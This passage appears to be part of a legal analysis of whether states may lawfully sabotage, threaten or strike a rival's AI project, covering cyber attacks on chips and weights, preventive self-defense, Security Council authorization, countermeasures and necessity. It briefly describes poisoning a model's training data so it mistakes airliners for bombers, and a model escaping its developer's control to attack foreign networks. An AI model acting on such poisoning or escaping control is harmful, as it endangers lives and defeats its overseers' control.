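Iran also had reasons for silence unrelated to the law. To accuse another state, it would have had to prove who was responsible and discuss the damage to a program that the Security Council had ordered it to suspend. A claim of armed attack would also have raised expectations of a military response. Iran's silence doesn't make Stuxnet lawful, but it leaves State B without a precedent. If State B called the destruction of its chips a use of force, it could cite many general government statements but no case in which a state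 had formally applied them to a cyberattack.

### Governments that accept force without physical damage

Several governments have said that a cyber operation might be a use of force even if it destroys nothing. Their official positions, which CCDCOE reproduces, differ on which operations would qualify.

France said in 2019 that it "does not rule out" that a cyber operation without physical effects could be a use of force. It would consider who launched the operation, how far the intrusion went, its actual or intended effects, and its target. One of its examples is breaking into military systems to weaken French defenses. The Netherlands said the same year that it could not rule out treating a cyber operation with a "very serious financial or economic impact" as a use of force.

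Norway was more specific in 2021, saying that digital sabotage of a power grid, a telecommunications network or the banking system could be a use of force if it severely disrupted the state or caused widespread economic effects. In 2022 Poland listed the deactivation of a missile defense system as an example, and in 2023 Ireland added a significant loss of function in critical infrastructure. Italy calls it controversial to count loss of function as force, but thinks doing so could be justified because hackers can now interrupt essential services without damaging anything.

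Other governments are more cautious about treating sabotage without physical damage as a use of force. Israel says there may be room to examine the question as practice develops, and Finland says the collapse of a financial system is a case that merits further consideration. Britain asks whether the effects are the same as or similar to those of physical weapons. The United States focuses on death, injury and destruction.

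The idea that economic harm alone can be force is hard to reconcile with how sanctions are treated. The Dutch position itself quotes expert advice that suspending trade or freezing assets has not counted as force, however much harm it does. A defender could distinguish hacking, which breaks into someone else's systems, from an embargo, in which a state withholds its own trade. That difference explains why the hacking is wrongful, which the rules on sovereignty and non-intervention already cover, but not why it is force.

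The supporting statements are also tentative. By saying "may" or "cannot be ruled out", a government keeps an option open without committing to use it. CCDCOE reports that no victim of a non-destructive operation against critical infrastructure has suggested that it was a use of force, so the Estonian complaint that Fidler describes apparently never became a formal claim.

Positions published since 2025 have not settled when sabotage becomes a use of force. Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea issued new or revised statements before the last UN working group session in July 2025. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* summarizes them mainly as statements on sovereignty and other rules. Thailand stressed that an operation below the threshold of force can still be unlawful. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs confirmed that the ban on force applies in cyberspace.

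At that final session, Brazil, the Netherlands, Britain and Finland wanted the group's report to address when a cyber operation becomes a use of force (Gronke and Steinbrecher 2026, *International law*). Israel and Russia resisted because states' views diverged, and the agreed text on force barely changed over the group's four years. States also disagreed about self-defense, and Cuba, Russia and Syria warned that applying it automatically would turn cyberspace into a theater of war.

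Talks continued in 2026 at the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, where Switzerland, on behalf of 33 states, proposed structured discussion of the ban on force and the right of self-defense. Italy said it would update its position in 2026, and Estonia was reviewing its own.

### Three attacks on one cluster

Suppose State B's company trains its model on 100,000 chips that cost $30,000 each to buy and $2 an hour to run. State A's intelligence service attacks them remotely, and nobody is hurt. Consider three alternatives:

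- The hackers disable the cooling and the automatic shutdowns, and 8,000 chips burn out. Replacing them costs $240 million.
- Malware stops all training for six weeks and then erases itself. Nothing breaks, but the idle chips cost the company about $200 million.
- The hackers delete the only copy of the finished weights. Training the model cost $400 million, and the servers still work.

| Factor | Burned chips | Halted training | Deleted weights |
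|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 8,000 machines destroyed | Six weeks lost, no damage | Finished model lost, no damage to machines |
| Immediacy | Minutes or hours | At once | At once |
| Directness | Cooling stops and chips overheat | Direct for the delay, indirect for lost sales | Direct |
| Invasiveness | High | High | High |
| Measurability | Easy to count | Easy for idle time, hard for a lost lead | Easy for training costs, hard for the model's value |
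| Military character | Weak, unless the armed forces need the model | The same | The same |
| State involvement | Full | Full | Full |
| Presumptive legality | None | Disputed, because it resembles economic pressure | Weak, because it goes beyond spying |

Most of the factors give similar results for all three attacks, so the dispute is mainly about severity. Burning out 8,000 chips would be a use of force under the Tallinn approach and very probably under the American one. A lawyer who requires catastrophic damage would disagree, and could point out that the company lost under a tenth of its chips. Experts would probably disagree about whether it was also an armed attack, as they did about Stuxnet, though the United States does not distinguish between a use of force and an armed attack.

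The halted training run costs almost as much, but most lawyers would not call it force. Even the more permissive governments would have trouble calling it that, because their civilian examples are services people already depend on, such as electricity and banking, and nobody depends on an unfinished model. A loss of $200 million is also far from a national economic crisis. The answer could change if the model was meant for State B's air defenses, since France's example of weakened defenses and Poland's example of a disabled missile shield would then be relevant. It could also change if the malware stopped a model that hospitals across the country were already using.

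Deleting the weights is the hardest of the three to classify. One lawyer would say that State A has damaged no object, because the drives still work. Another would reply that the company has lost something that took months to make, and that burning a factory's only set of molds would plainly be destruction. Israel supported the first view in its statement to the Global Mechanism, saying that data has no meaningful physical form and warning against automatically transferring rules made for the physical world. Under the Dutch approach, the economic impact would matter, and losing $400 million might be ruinous for the company but minor for the state.

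The narrower view is more likely to prevail, since few governments have so far said that destroying data is force in itself. The case for treating the destruction of a model's weights as force also depends on every copy being lost, which would be unusual. Developers normally keep several copies, and if one survives, the company may need only hours to restore the model.

Poisoning training data could become a use of force later, when the model causes harm. Corn and Jensen doubted that poisoning would normally qualify, but a model corrupted by State A might lead State B's air defense forces to shoot down an airliner. In its 2020 position, Australia counts indirect consequences that the attacker intended or could reasonably have expected. State A would argue that State B's officers broke the causal chain by trusting the model. That argument would be weak if State A had designed the flaw to make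 the model mistake airliners for bombers.

### A missile or a bomb

A peacetime missile strike on the data center is armed force in the ordinary sense, so it is clearly a use of force. The American test for cyber operations compares them to a missile or bomb, and the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes bombarding another state's territory or using any weapons against it. Some lawyers require a minimum level of intensity for a use of force, but a missile that wrecks a large building and may kill its staff exceeds any plausible minimum. The strike would almost certainly also be an armed attack.

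Like the sovereignty rule, the prohibition on the use of force applies even if a private company owns the building. It also applies whether State A fires a missile or sends an agent with explosives. After French agents bombed the *Rainbow Warrior*, New Zealand complained that the attack had violated its sovereignty and the UN Charter. State A could strike lawfully only with State B's consent, under a Security Council authorization, or in self-defense.

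## Self-defense against an AI project that has not yet caused harm

A state may act in self-defense without anyone's permission, so if State A bombed an AI project run by its rival, State B, it would very probably claim self-defense. The claim would be hard to justify because the project would not yet have hurt anyone. State A would be acting on a fear of what State B might do with the finished model, or of what the model might do if State B lost control of it.

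Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that such a fear can justify sabotage. Replying to critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, they say that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, and that critics who call the threat of sabotage coercive are mistaking self-defense for aggression. But the UN Charter does not use the term "act of war", and State A would have to identify an armed attack to claim self-defense.

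### What Article 51 requires

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the "inherent right" of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs" against a member state. The right lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace. Other states may help the victim if it asks them to, which lawyers call collective self-defense.

A state that uses force in self-defense must report it to the UN Security Council immediately. If State A covertly burns out State B's chips, it can't meet this requirement and still deny the sabotage. The International Court of Justice said in 1986 that a failure to report may suggest that the state did not believe it was acting in self-defense.

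Customary law also requires self-defense to be necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary only if peaceful means have failed or are unlikely to work. It is proportionate only if it is limited to what is needed to avert the attack. This requirement is separate from the rule on civilian harm in war, which is also called proportionality.

Lawyers usually trace these conditions to the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. In December 1837, a British force crossed the Niagara River into the United States and burned the ship. At least one American died. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted the standard but said it had met it.

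### Imminent attacks and the last window of opportunity

Lawyers disagree about whether a state must wait until an attack "occurs" before using force in self-defense. Middle East Eye summarizes three positions that the legal scholar Marko Milanovic identified. The narrowest permits force only after an attack. The second, called anticipatory self-defense, also permits force against an imminent attack. The widest, called preventive self-defense, permits force against a future threat, especially one to the state's existence. Milanovic says most international lawyers consider this last position untenable.

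The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* cites the Nicaragua judgment in support of the narrowest view, although the Court expressed no view in that case on responses to imminent attacks. Australia and several NATO members, including Britain and the United States, accept anticipatory self-defense, according to the legal magazine JUSTICE.

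Imminence used to mean that the attack was about to begin. Michael Schmitt explains in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025) that the attacks of September 11, 2001, led some lawyers to reconsider this definition, because a terrorist group or a state might use weapons of mass destruction without warning. In 2003 he proposed asking instead whether the victim had reached its last window of opportunity to defend itself effectively. The attacker must also be capable of carrying out the attack and have irrevocably committed itself to doing so. If any of these conditions is missing, the strike is preventive, and Schmitt sees no legal basis for it without the Security Council's approval.

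Most of the Tallinn experts adopted a similar test in their commentary on Rule 73, which extends self-defense to imminent cyber attacks. Suppose State B has built a model that can disable State A's air defenses, State B's generals have ordered an attack for Saturday, and only a strike on the data center can stop it. State A could invoke Rule 73 on Thursday, but not while State B was still training the model and had not decided how to use it.

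Lawyers disagree about how far the imminence test stretches. In 2016 the State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, gave a speech on imminence. Just Security's *The Egan speech and the Bush Doctrine* recounts that Jack Goldsmith, a former US government lawyer, thought Egan's view was virtually the same as President George W. Bush's doctrine of preemption. Daniel Bethlehem, a former British government lawyer, saw a big difference between the two.

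### Osirak, Iraq and Syria

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel said it had acted in anticipatory self-defense. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid in Resolution 487 as a clear violation of the UN Charter and said Iraq was entitled to redress.

Osirak is the closest precedent for an attack on an unfinished AI facility, and it weighs against State A. The United States voted for the Security Council resolution condemning Israel's strike on the reactor. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) quotes the American view that having "the military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" is not enough to justify defensive force. In the Council, the American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, relied on the narrower ground that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means.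 Iraq had also accepted international inspections of its reactor. State A could argue that no inspectors visit State B's data center, but that would help it only with the necessity requirement.

The Bush administration came closest to claiming a right to preventive self-defense. Its 2002 National Security Strategy called for a broader concept of imminence, and officials argued that Iraq might give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists. But when the United States invaded in March 2003, it based its legal case on Iraq's breach of a Security Council ceasefire resolution, according to Just Security. Britain's attorney general, Peter Goldsmith, had privately advised that month that international law gave no right to use force against a threat that was not imminent. The invading forces found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction.

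In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Al-Kibar in Syria that the International Atomic Energy Agency later judged very likely to have been a reactor. Few governments objected, and the UN Security Council did not condemn the raid. This silence is weak evidence of a right to preventive self-defense. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, and Israel did not acknowledge the raid until 2018, so governments had no Israeli legal claim to accept or reject.

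### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile program and military leaders on June 13, 2025, and killed nuclear scientists. Israel's ambassador, Danon, and foreign minister, Sa'ar, defended the operation in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon and Sa'ar 2025). Sa'ar called it a last resort and "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". This claim is broader than Schmitt's test allows, because Schmitt asks whether the victim has one last chance to stop an attack, whereas Sa'ar був describing a last chance to stop a rival from getting a weapon. Sa'ar also cited imminent missile and proxy attacks, so he did not rely on the broader claim alone.

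Schmitt considered the case difficult. Iran's leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades, and he thought the side making such threats should bear the risk of a misunderstanding. Iran had no nuclear weapon, but he was willing to count one it might soon acquire, since Iran could quickly hide it underground. He was least sure whether this was the last window of opportunity to act, because American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days after the attack. He found a plausible argument on each side.

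Other lawyers were more definite. Milanovic called Israel's use of force "almost certainly illegal", and the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) also rejected the claim of self-defense. *Assessing the Legality* defended the strikes as a response to an imminent attack. An analysis from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argued that Israel and Iran had been in an armed conflict since at least April 2024, so Israel did not have to show imminence again before each attack.

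The United States relied on a similar theory after it and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), it described the operation as the latest stage of an ongoing conflict and justified it as both self-defense and the collective defense of Israel. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had also argued that Israel was about to strike and Iran would probably retaliate against American bases, a rationale that Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* examines. That argument is circular if Israel's strike was unlawful, because Iran would then have had a right to defend itself.

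On April 21 the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, published a longer defense, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). The memorandum says the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". A footnote goes further than the main argument needs, saying that the last effective opportunity to stop a nuclear attack by Iran or another "rogue regime" would be before that regime obtains a nuclear weapon.

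Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* objects that the existence of an armed conflict doesn't show who had the right to start or resume it. Russia and Ukraine had been in conflict since 2014, and nobody thinks that made the 2022 invasion lawful. President Trump had also declared the June 2025 war officially over. The critique notes that, according to the Omani mediators, technical talks were due to continue the week after the February attack.

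*The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (Just Security, 2026), by Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, reports that governments were less critical of the attack on Iran than lawyers were. Canada and Australia supported it within hours. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand backed its aims without judging its legality. Spain and Italy rejected its legality, France criticized it, and the African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that classifying the events under international law would have "relatively little effect". His statement may encourage another state to attack, but it isn't evidence that Germany believes in a right to strike early.

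The Iranian precedent is therefore less useful to State A than it might seem. The ongoing-conflict theory helps only states that are already fighting, and State A and State B are at peace. The footnote in the April memorandum would help more, but it concerns nuclear weapons in the hands of an openly hostile government. A Chinese claim to preventive self-defense against American data centers would also be hard to reconcile with China's own position on Iran. According to Security Council Report (2026), China joined Russia in asking for an emergency Council meeting about what they called an "unprovoked and reckless act of military aggression".

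### A rival close to superintelligence

Suppose State B's leading AI company announces that its models now do most of its research and that it expects superintelligence within a year. State A's intelligence agency believes the forecast and concludes that State B will soon be able to defeat any other country. State A's president asks whether attacking the company's data center would be lawful.

State A would have to identify the armed attack it is trying to stop, and training a model is not an armed attack. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice declined to treat possession of those weapons as an unlawful threat in itself, and an unfinished model is a much weaker basis for force than a nuclear arsenal. Economic dominance would not be an armed attack either, even if it left State A poor and powerless. State A would need to show that State B was going to use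 the model to kill people or destroy things on a large scale.

It would also have to show that State B intended to attack. The company wants to sell a product, and State B's government may not have decided how its army would use the model. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that no state could trust a rival with sole control of superintelligence, whatever the rival promised. For example, they note that American assurances would not reassure Russia. They may be right about Russia's fears, but Schmitt's test requires the attacker to have irrevocably committed to attacking, and the potential victim's distrust does not prove that commitment.

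If State A fears that State B will lose control of the model, intent is even harder to find, because State B would not be planning an attack. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 spread radioactive material over much of Europe, and no government treated it as a Soviet armed attack. An uncontrolled superintelligence could be far more dangerous, but self-defense applies to attacks, so a government worried about an accident would need another justification, such as the plea of necessity.

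Timing is another problem. Delaney stresses that superintelligence has no discrete threshold, and that the gap between the two sides' capabilities is the danger to a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as a red line. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals "plenty of time to disrupt" it. That estimate supports their strategy but weakens the claim of self-defense, since State A could use the time to negotiate instead. If the process took only days, the last window to act might be closing, but State A might not notice in time.

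State A would then have to show that nothing short of force would work. It could propose mutual limits with inspections, ask the Security Council to act, or speed up its own program. It could even steal the weights, which many lawyers would not consider a violation of international law. Delaney notes that a country able to keep stealing its rival's models might never fall far behind, though it would still need enough chips to use them. State B could make force harder to justify by reassuring State A. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that the United States do this by trying to convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI against them. If State B refused every offer of inspections, State A would have a better case that force was necessary, but there would still be no armed attack to defend against.

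The strike would also have to work. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a developer can rebuild a destroyed data center or move its training elsewhere. A single missile might therefore achieve too little to count as necessary, while a campaign large enough to stop State B permanently might be disproportionate. The most extreme attack on Delaney's list is a set of nuclear explosions high above the United States that would wreck electronics across the country. This could hardly be proportionate to a threat from a few data centers.

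On these facts, the strike would be preventive and unlawful. State A's case would be much stronger if it obtained a copy of an order to use the model in an attack and had no other way to stop that attack. The strike would then be a response to the planned attack, and the law would treat the data center much as it treats a missile base.

### Whether the law should allow earlier strikes

The best argument for a wider right of self-defense is that State A may not get a later chance to defend itself. A state that waits for a conventional invasion can still fight back, but a superintelligent system might disable State A's defenses before State A could respond. State B might form hostile intentions only after it had become too strong to stop. In that case, a rule that requires both capability and intent would not permit State A to act until it could no longer defend itself.

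Supporters of this argument can cite the 1996 opinion, in which the Court could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's "very survival" was at stake. Schmitt infers that states deserve more leeway against existential threats. But the Court was addressing which weapons a state may use in an extreme case of self-defense, not how early it may act. In a 2005 case between Congo and Uganda, the Court said that Article 51 does not let a state use force outside the article's strict limits to protect perceived security interests.

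Shany and Cohen describe the nineteenth-century right of self-preservation, under which a state could do almost anything to survive. They suspect that some governments have begun to rely on it implicitly because the Security Council is paralyzed. They consider its revival highly problematic, since any government could abuse it. Israel could at least point to decades of Iranian threats to destroy it, whereas State B may never have threatened State A.

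If self-defense did not require a planned attack, states could use force just to stop other countries from growing strong. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. China tested its first bomb in 1964, and the United States came to tolerate it. This shows how easily a government can mistake a rival's rise for a coming attack, though it doesn't prove that every such risk is tolerable.

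The wider rule would also apply to every country. If the United States and China were both close to superintelligence, each could claim that the other's project threatened its survival, and each would have a right to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves expect that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they could neither disrupt their rivals' projects nor steal their models. The wider rule would give Russia a legal basis for bombing an American data center.

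Even an honest government would struggle to find good evidence of the threat. Intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons programs, which involved known materials and methods, whereas here they would have to assess a system that nobody has built before. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a rival could reliably assess how dangerous an AI project was. Executives might exaggerate their progress to attract investors, and State A could mistake those claims for proof of an existential threat.

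Lubin (2025) argues in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* that the law focuses on starting and fighting wars and neglects the peacetime development of military technology. Negotiating limits on dangerous AI would be a better response to this gap than expanding self-defense, because a treaty could set thresholds and provide for inspections, while self-defense lets the state that wants to attack make the first judgment about whether force is justified. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to shift toward accepting disruption as governments come to understand the danger. So far, no government has formally claimed a right to strike a foreign AI project because of what the project might become.

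### Announcing the policy in advance

Article 2(4) also prohibits threats of force, and the Court explained in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. State A may therefore announce that it will destroy any data center from which State B is about to launch an armed attack, but not any data center that trains a model above a certain size.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails legally. A nuclear power that promises to retaliate against a nuclear attack is threatening to respond to an armed attack, although its choice of weapon may be unlawful. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, write that their strategy does not depend on retaliation and that states would disrupt a project as soon as they perceived it as an imminent threat. Threatening to do this with a missile strike would violate Article 2(4) if no armed attack was imminent.

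A brief ultimatum can be an unlawful threat of force. In 2000, Surinamese patrol boats ordered an oil rig licensed by Guyana to leave disputed waters within 12 hours or face the consequences. Suriname never fired a shot, but in 2007 an arbitration tribunal found that it had unlawfully threatened force. By contrast, the International Court of Justice did not regard American military exercises near Nicaragua's border as a threat of force. A demand that State B shut down a named data center by Friday would resemble the order to the rig. A vague statement that superintelligence would have "serious consequences" probably would not count as a threat of force, though it would also deter less. Wildeford and Delaney already doubt that rivals would find such threats credible.

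Governments often make threats of this kind without legal consequences. Crisis Group recorded that Iran's ambassador complained to the Security Council about Israel's "explicit threat" against Iran's nuclear program. Such threats continued. The greater danger for State A may be that its announcement strengthens State B's claim to self-defense. If State A has the missiles, has promised to use them once State B crosses a red line, and begins preparing to launch as State B nears that line, State B could argue that an attack on it is imminent.

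### Security Council authorization

The Security Council can authorize action that a single state may not take on its own. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, it may respond to a threat to the peace, which need not be an armed attack. *Internet Attacks* therefore describes the Council's threshold for authorizing force as lower than the threshold for self-defense. The Council may impose sanctions under Article 41 and authorize military action under Article 42 if it considers sanctions inadequate.

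The Council has treated dangerous technology as a threat to peace before. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, it called the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons such a threat and required every state to keep these weapons from terrorists. From 2006 it ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, but did not authorize force. The Council could similarly order a state to halt a training run, demand inspections, and authorize a strike if the state refused.

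The Security Council can authorize force only with nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. The leading AI projects are in the United States and China, and each country could veto any resolution against its own. A veto wouldn't give other states the right to act alone, so they would have no lawful way to use force against the projects they fear most unless an armed attack was imminent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also cites both countries' nuclear weapons as a practical obstacle.

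The veto would matter less if the United States and China agreed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the two countries lead a coalition that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, monitor smaller ones, and disrupt the development of superintelligence if necessary. If a third country pursued a prohibited project, the United States and China could ask the Security Council to authorize a strike. They would then need seven more votes and no veto from the other three permanent members.

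A treaty could not by itself authorize its members to strike a country that had refused to join, because treaties bind only their parties. Even among the members, Article 103 of the UN Charter gives Charter obligations priority over conflicting agreements. The coalition could impose sanctions on the country or refuse to sell it chips, but without the Security Council's authorization it could not lawfully bomb the country's data center just because the project had crossed the coalition's threshold.

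## Countermeasures, necessity and consent

State A cannot lawfully bomb State B's AI project just because it fears the result, but it may have an excuse for a lesser operation. Three of the justifications that international law accepts for otherwise unlawful conduct could apply to sabotage or intrusive spying: State B agreed to the operation (consent), the operation responds to an earlier wrong by State B (a countermeasure), or State A had no other way to avert a disaster (necessity).

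The International Law Commission defined countermeasures, necessity and consent in its articles on state responsibility. The Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) contains the full text. The UN General Assembly took note of the articles in December 2001, according to a Red Cross reprint of the International Law Commission (2001) report.

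Article 50 bars countermeasures that involve force. Under Article 26, nothing excuses the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule that states cannot contract out of, and most lawyers count at least the ban on aggression as one. Countermeasures and necessity could therefore excuse State A for freezing a computing cluster or poisoning training data, but probably not for burning out thousands of chips.

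### Consent

Consent excuses an act only within the limits the state agreed to. If State B invites State A's inspectors to count the chips in a data center, they may not also copy the model weights. The consent must also come from State B's government. The company that owns the site might give foreign inspectors a password, but it cannot waive the state's objection to foreign officials investigating on State B's territory.

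A government will rarely invite a rival to sabotage a project it supports. It might invite sabotage, or even the use of force, if it had lost control of a model and needed help shutting down the servers.

### The conditions for a countermeasure

Suppose State B's hackers poison the data for State A's air defense model, and this counts as a prohibited intervention. State A wants to respond by freezing State B's largest training cluster. Articles 49 to 54 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility set the conditions for such a countermeasure.

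State A may take a countermeasure only in response to a wrong State B has already committed, not to prevent one. The aim must be to make State B stop the wrong and repair the harm, not to punish it. Even if the poisoning ended months ago, State B owes reparation, including any lost profits that State A can establish, and State A may take countermeasures to obtain it. Once State B has paid, State A must unfreeze the cluster.

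State A must first call on State B to meet its obligations, then announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. The announcement would give State B time to close the security hole State A planned to use. Article 52 therefore allows urgent countermeasures without the announcement or the offer, but still requires the initial demand. Britain's attorney general went further in 2018, saying that a state need not always give notice if doing so would expose sensitive capabilities. But a secret countermeasure can hardly serve its purpose, because State B has no reason to compensate State A if it blames its own engineers for the frozen cluster.

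The response must also be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake. The International Court of Justice applied this test in a 1997 case about dams on the Danube. Hungary had broken a treaty by abandoning its part of the project, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting 80 to 90 percent of the river's water for its own use. The Court found the diversion disproportionate. Freezing one cluster for a few weeks might be commensurate with the loss of a defense model, but freezing every cluster in State B, including those that serve hospitals, would not be.

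State A must, as far as possible, choose a measure that lets it resume its own obligations later. It could encrypt the cluster's files and hand over the key once State B complies. Deleting the only copy of a model's weights would be much harder to justify. So would poisoning State B's data in return, since nobody could be sure of finding every corrupted example afterward.

A countermeasure against State B excuses only the breach of a duty owed to State B. If the frozen cluster also holds a model that State C's government uses, State A may have wronged State C. State A must also respect fundamental human rights and the inviolability of embassies and their archives, which could limit what it does in a shared data center.

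### Whether building dangerous AI is a wrong

State A's harder problem is that State B may only have trained a model. No treaty forbids that, and AI research is seldom a prohibited intervention either, as Corn and Jensen concluded.

The duty to prevent cross-border harm might fill the gap. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter at Trail, British Columbia, that damaged land in Washington State. The International Court of Justice said in 1949 that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights. In a 2025 opinion on climate change, the court confirmed that states must take care to prevent significant environmental harm, including harm from private companies' emissions.

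Besides its articles on state responsibility, the International Law Commission drafted articles on hazardous activities in 2001. They cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm abroad, which is how many people describe the risk from advanced AI. The articles apply only to harm caused by an activity's physical consequences. They would arguably cover damage to foreign power stations by a model that escaped its developer's control, but they would not cover foreign programmers losing their jobs to a model.

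Even if the duty extends to AI, it requires State B only to take reasonable care, not to guarantee safety. State B could point to licensing rules, safety tests and a working plan for shutting the model down. Under Article 14 of the articles on state responsibility, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. If the duty is of that kind, State A would have no right to take countermeasures until the catastrophe had begun.

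State A's best answer is that some duties of prevention apply before any harm occurs. In 2015, the International Court of Justice rejected Nicaragua's claim over sediment from Costa Rica's road, but still found that Costa Rica had broken international law by failing to assess the road's environmental impact in advance. By analogy, State B might break international law by letting a company train a potentially catastrophic model without any assessment of the danger to other countries. No court has extended the duty that far, and most precedents concern rivers, air and soil.

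The analogy would also justify very little action by State A. Its countermeasure would have to aim at getting State B to carry out the assessment. If State B then did a serious assessment, concluded that the risk was acceptable and resumed training, State A would have to end the countermeasure.

### Necessity and a feared catastrophe

Necessity is more promising in one respect, because it does not depend on any wrong by State B. Article 25 allows a state to break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously harm an essential interest of the state owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. A state that contributed to the danger cannot rely on necessity.

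Human extinction is a grave peril. Scher and colleagues report that many experts estimate around a 10% chance that future AI will cause it. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at all tasks. They argue that a 10% risk is reason enough to stop development.

It is much less clear that the peril is imminent. In the Danube case, Hungary pleaded necessity, saying that the dams threatened its environment and Budapest's drinking water. The Court accepted that the environment was an essential interest but rejected the plea. It said a distant peril can count as imminent if it is already certain and inevitable, which gives State A more room than the law of self-defense does. But a 10% chance is far from inevitable. The Commission's commentary allows some uncertainty about the future as long as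 the evidence clearly establishes the peril, but experts currently disagree about whether the peril exists. State A would have a stronger plea if a particular model in State B had escaped its developer's control and begun attacking foreign networks.

State A must also show that sabotage is the only way to protect itself. The plea of necessity fails if other lawful means are available, even if they cost more, so State A would have to explain why negotiation or sanctions could not work. Sabotage might not remove the danger either. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Disabling the leading project could similarly mean that the next developer reaches superintelligence slightly later. State A could reply that six months would give it time to negotiate, but sabotage would then delay the peril rather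 than avert it.

Whether sabotage seriously harms State B's essential interests depends on the target. Disabling the models on which State B's banks and air defenses rely probably would, but interrupting one experimental run for two weeks probably would not. State A might reply that extinction would destroy State B's interests as well. That is a fair reply if the peril is real, but State B disputes that it is.

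A state that contributed to the danger cannot plead necessity, and this condition may be the hardest to meet for the countries best able to carry out sabotage. China or the United States would be pleading necessity for stopping a rival while companies on its own territory raced toward the same technology. A country without an advanced AI industry could make the plea more convincingly but would probably find the sabotage harder to carry out.

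The wreck of the *Torrey Canyon* is an example of an emergency that fits the plea of necessity. In 1967 the Liberian tanker ran aground off Cornwall and spilled oil. After attempts to save the ship and contain the spill had failed, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. No state protested. State A's position would be different, because it would be acting on a forecast against a working facility inside State B, whereas the oil was already in the water and the ship was an abandoned wreck outside any state's territory.

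A state whose plea succeeds may still have to pay for the losses it caused. Article 27 leaves this question open, so State A might owe State B compensation for weeks of idle chips.

### Proving who was responsible

A state that has suffered spying or sabotage must identify the culprit before it can take countermeasures. Investigators may trace an attack to a computer without knowing who was using it, or identify the hacker without knowing who gave the orders. Necessity does not depend on who was responsible, so a victim might invoke it to shut down a foreign server that was directing an attack on its hospitals. Kurosaki doubts that necessity would help the victim of a secretly poisoned model, since a hidden flaw is hard to present as an imminent peril.

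The articles do not set a standard of proof. The International Court of Justice generally demands stronger evidence for graver charges, and in 2007 it required "fully conclusive" evidence in a case about genocide. In the *Oil Platforms* case, the United States had found mines near its damaged warship, and their serial numbers matched those of known Iranian mines. The Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and did not hold Iran responsible. A match between the code used against a data center and a foreign agency's known tools could also be found inconclusive, especially since hackers can copy one another's tools.

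Most disputes never reach a court, so governments decide for themselves how sure they need to be of who was responsible before they respond. A UN expert group said in 2015 that states should substantiate their accusations, but Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that a state has no legal duty to publish its evidence. Under the International Law Commission's commentary, the state that acts bears the risk of error. If State A freezes State B's cluster and later learns that State C poisoned State A's data, State A has committed a wrong against State B.

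State responsibility is even harder to prove when private hackers carry out the operation. Under Articles 5 and 7, a company that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority acts for the state even when it exceeds its instructions. This rule would make American responsibility more likely under the program announced in August 2026. A state can also become responsible afterward by adopting private conduct as its own, as Iran did when it endorsed the seizure of the American embassy. If a criminal gang steals model weights and sells them to State A, State A probably does not become responsible for the theft just by buying them, but it might if it publicly declared that the gang had acted for the nation.

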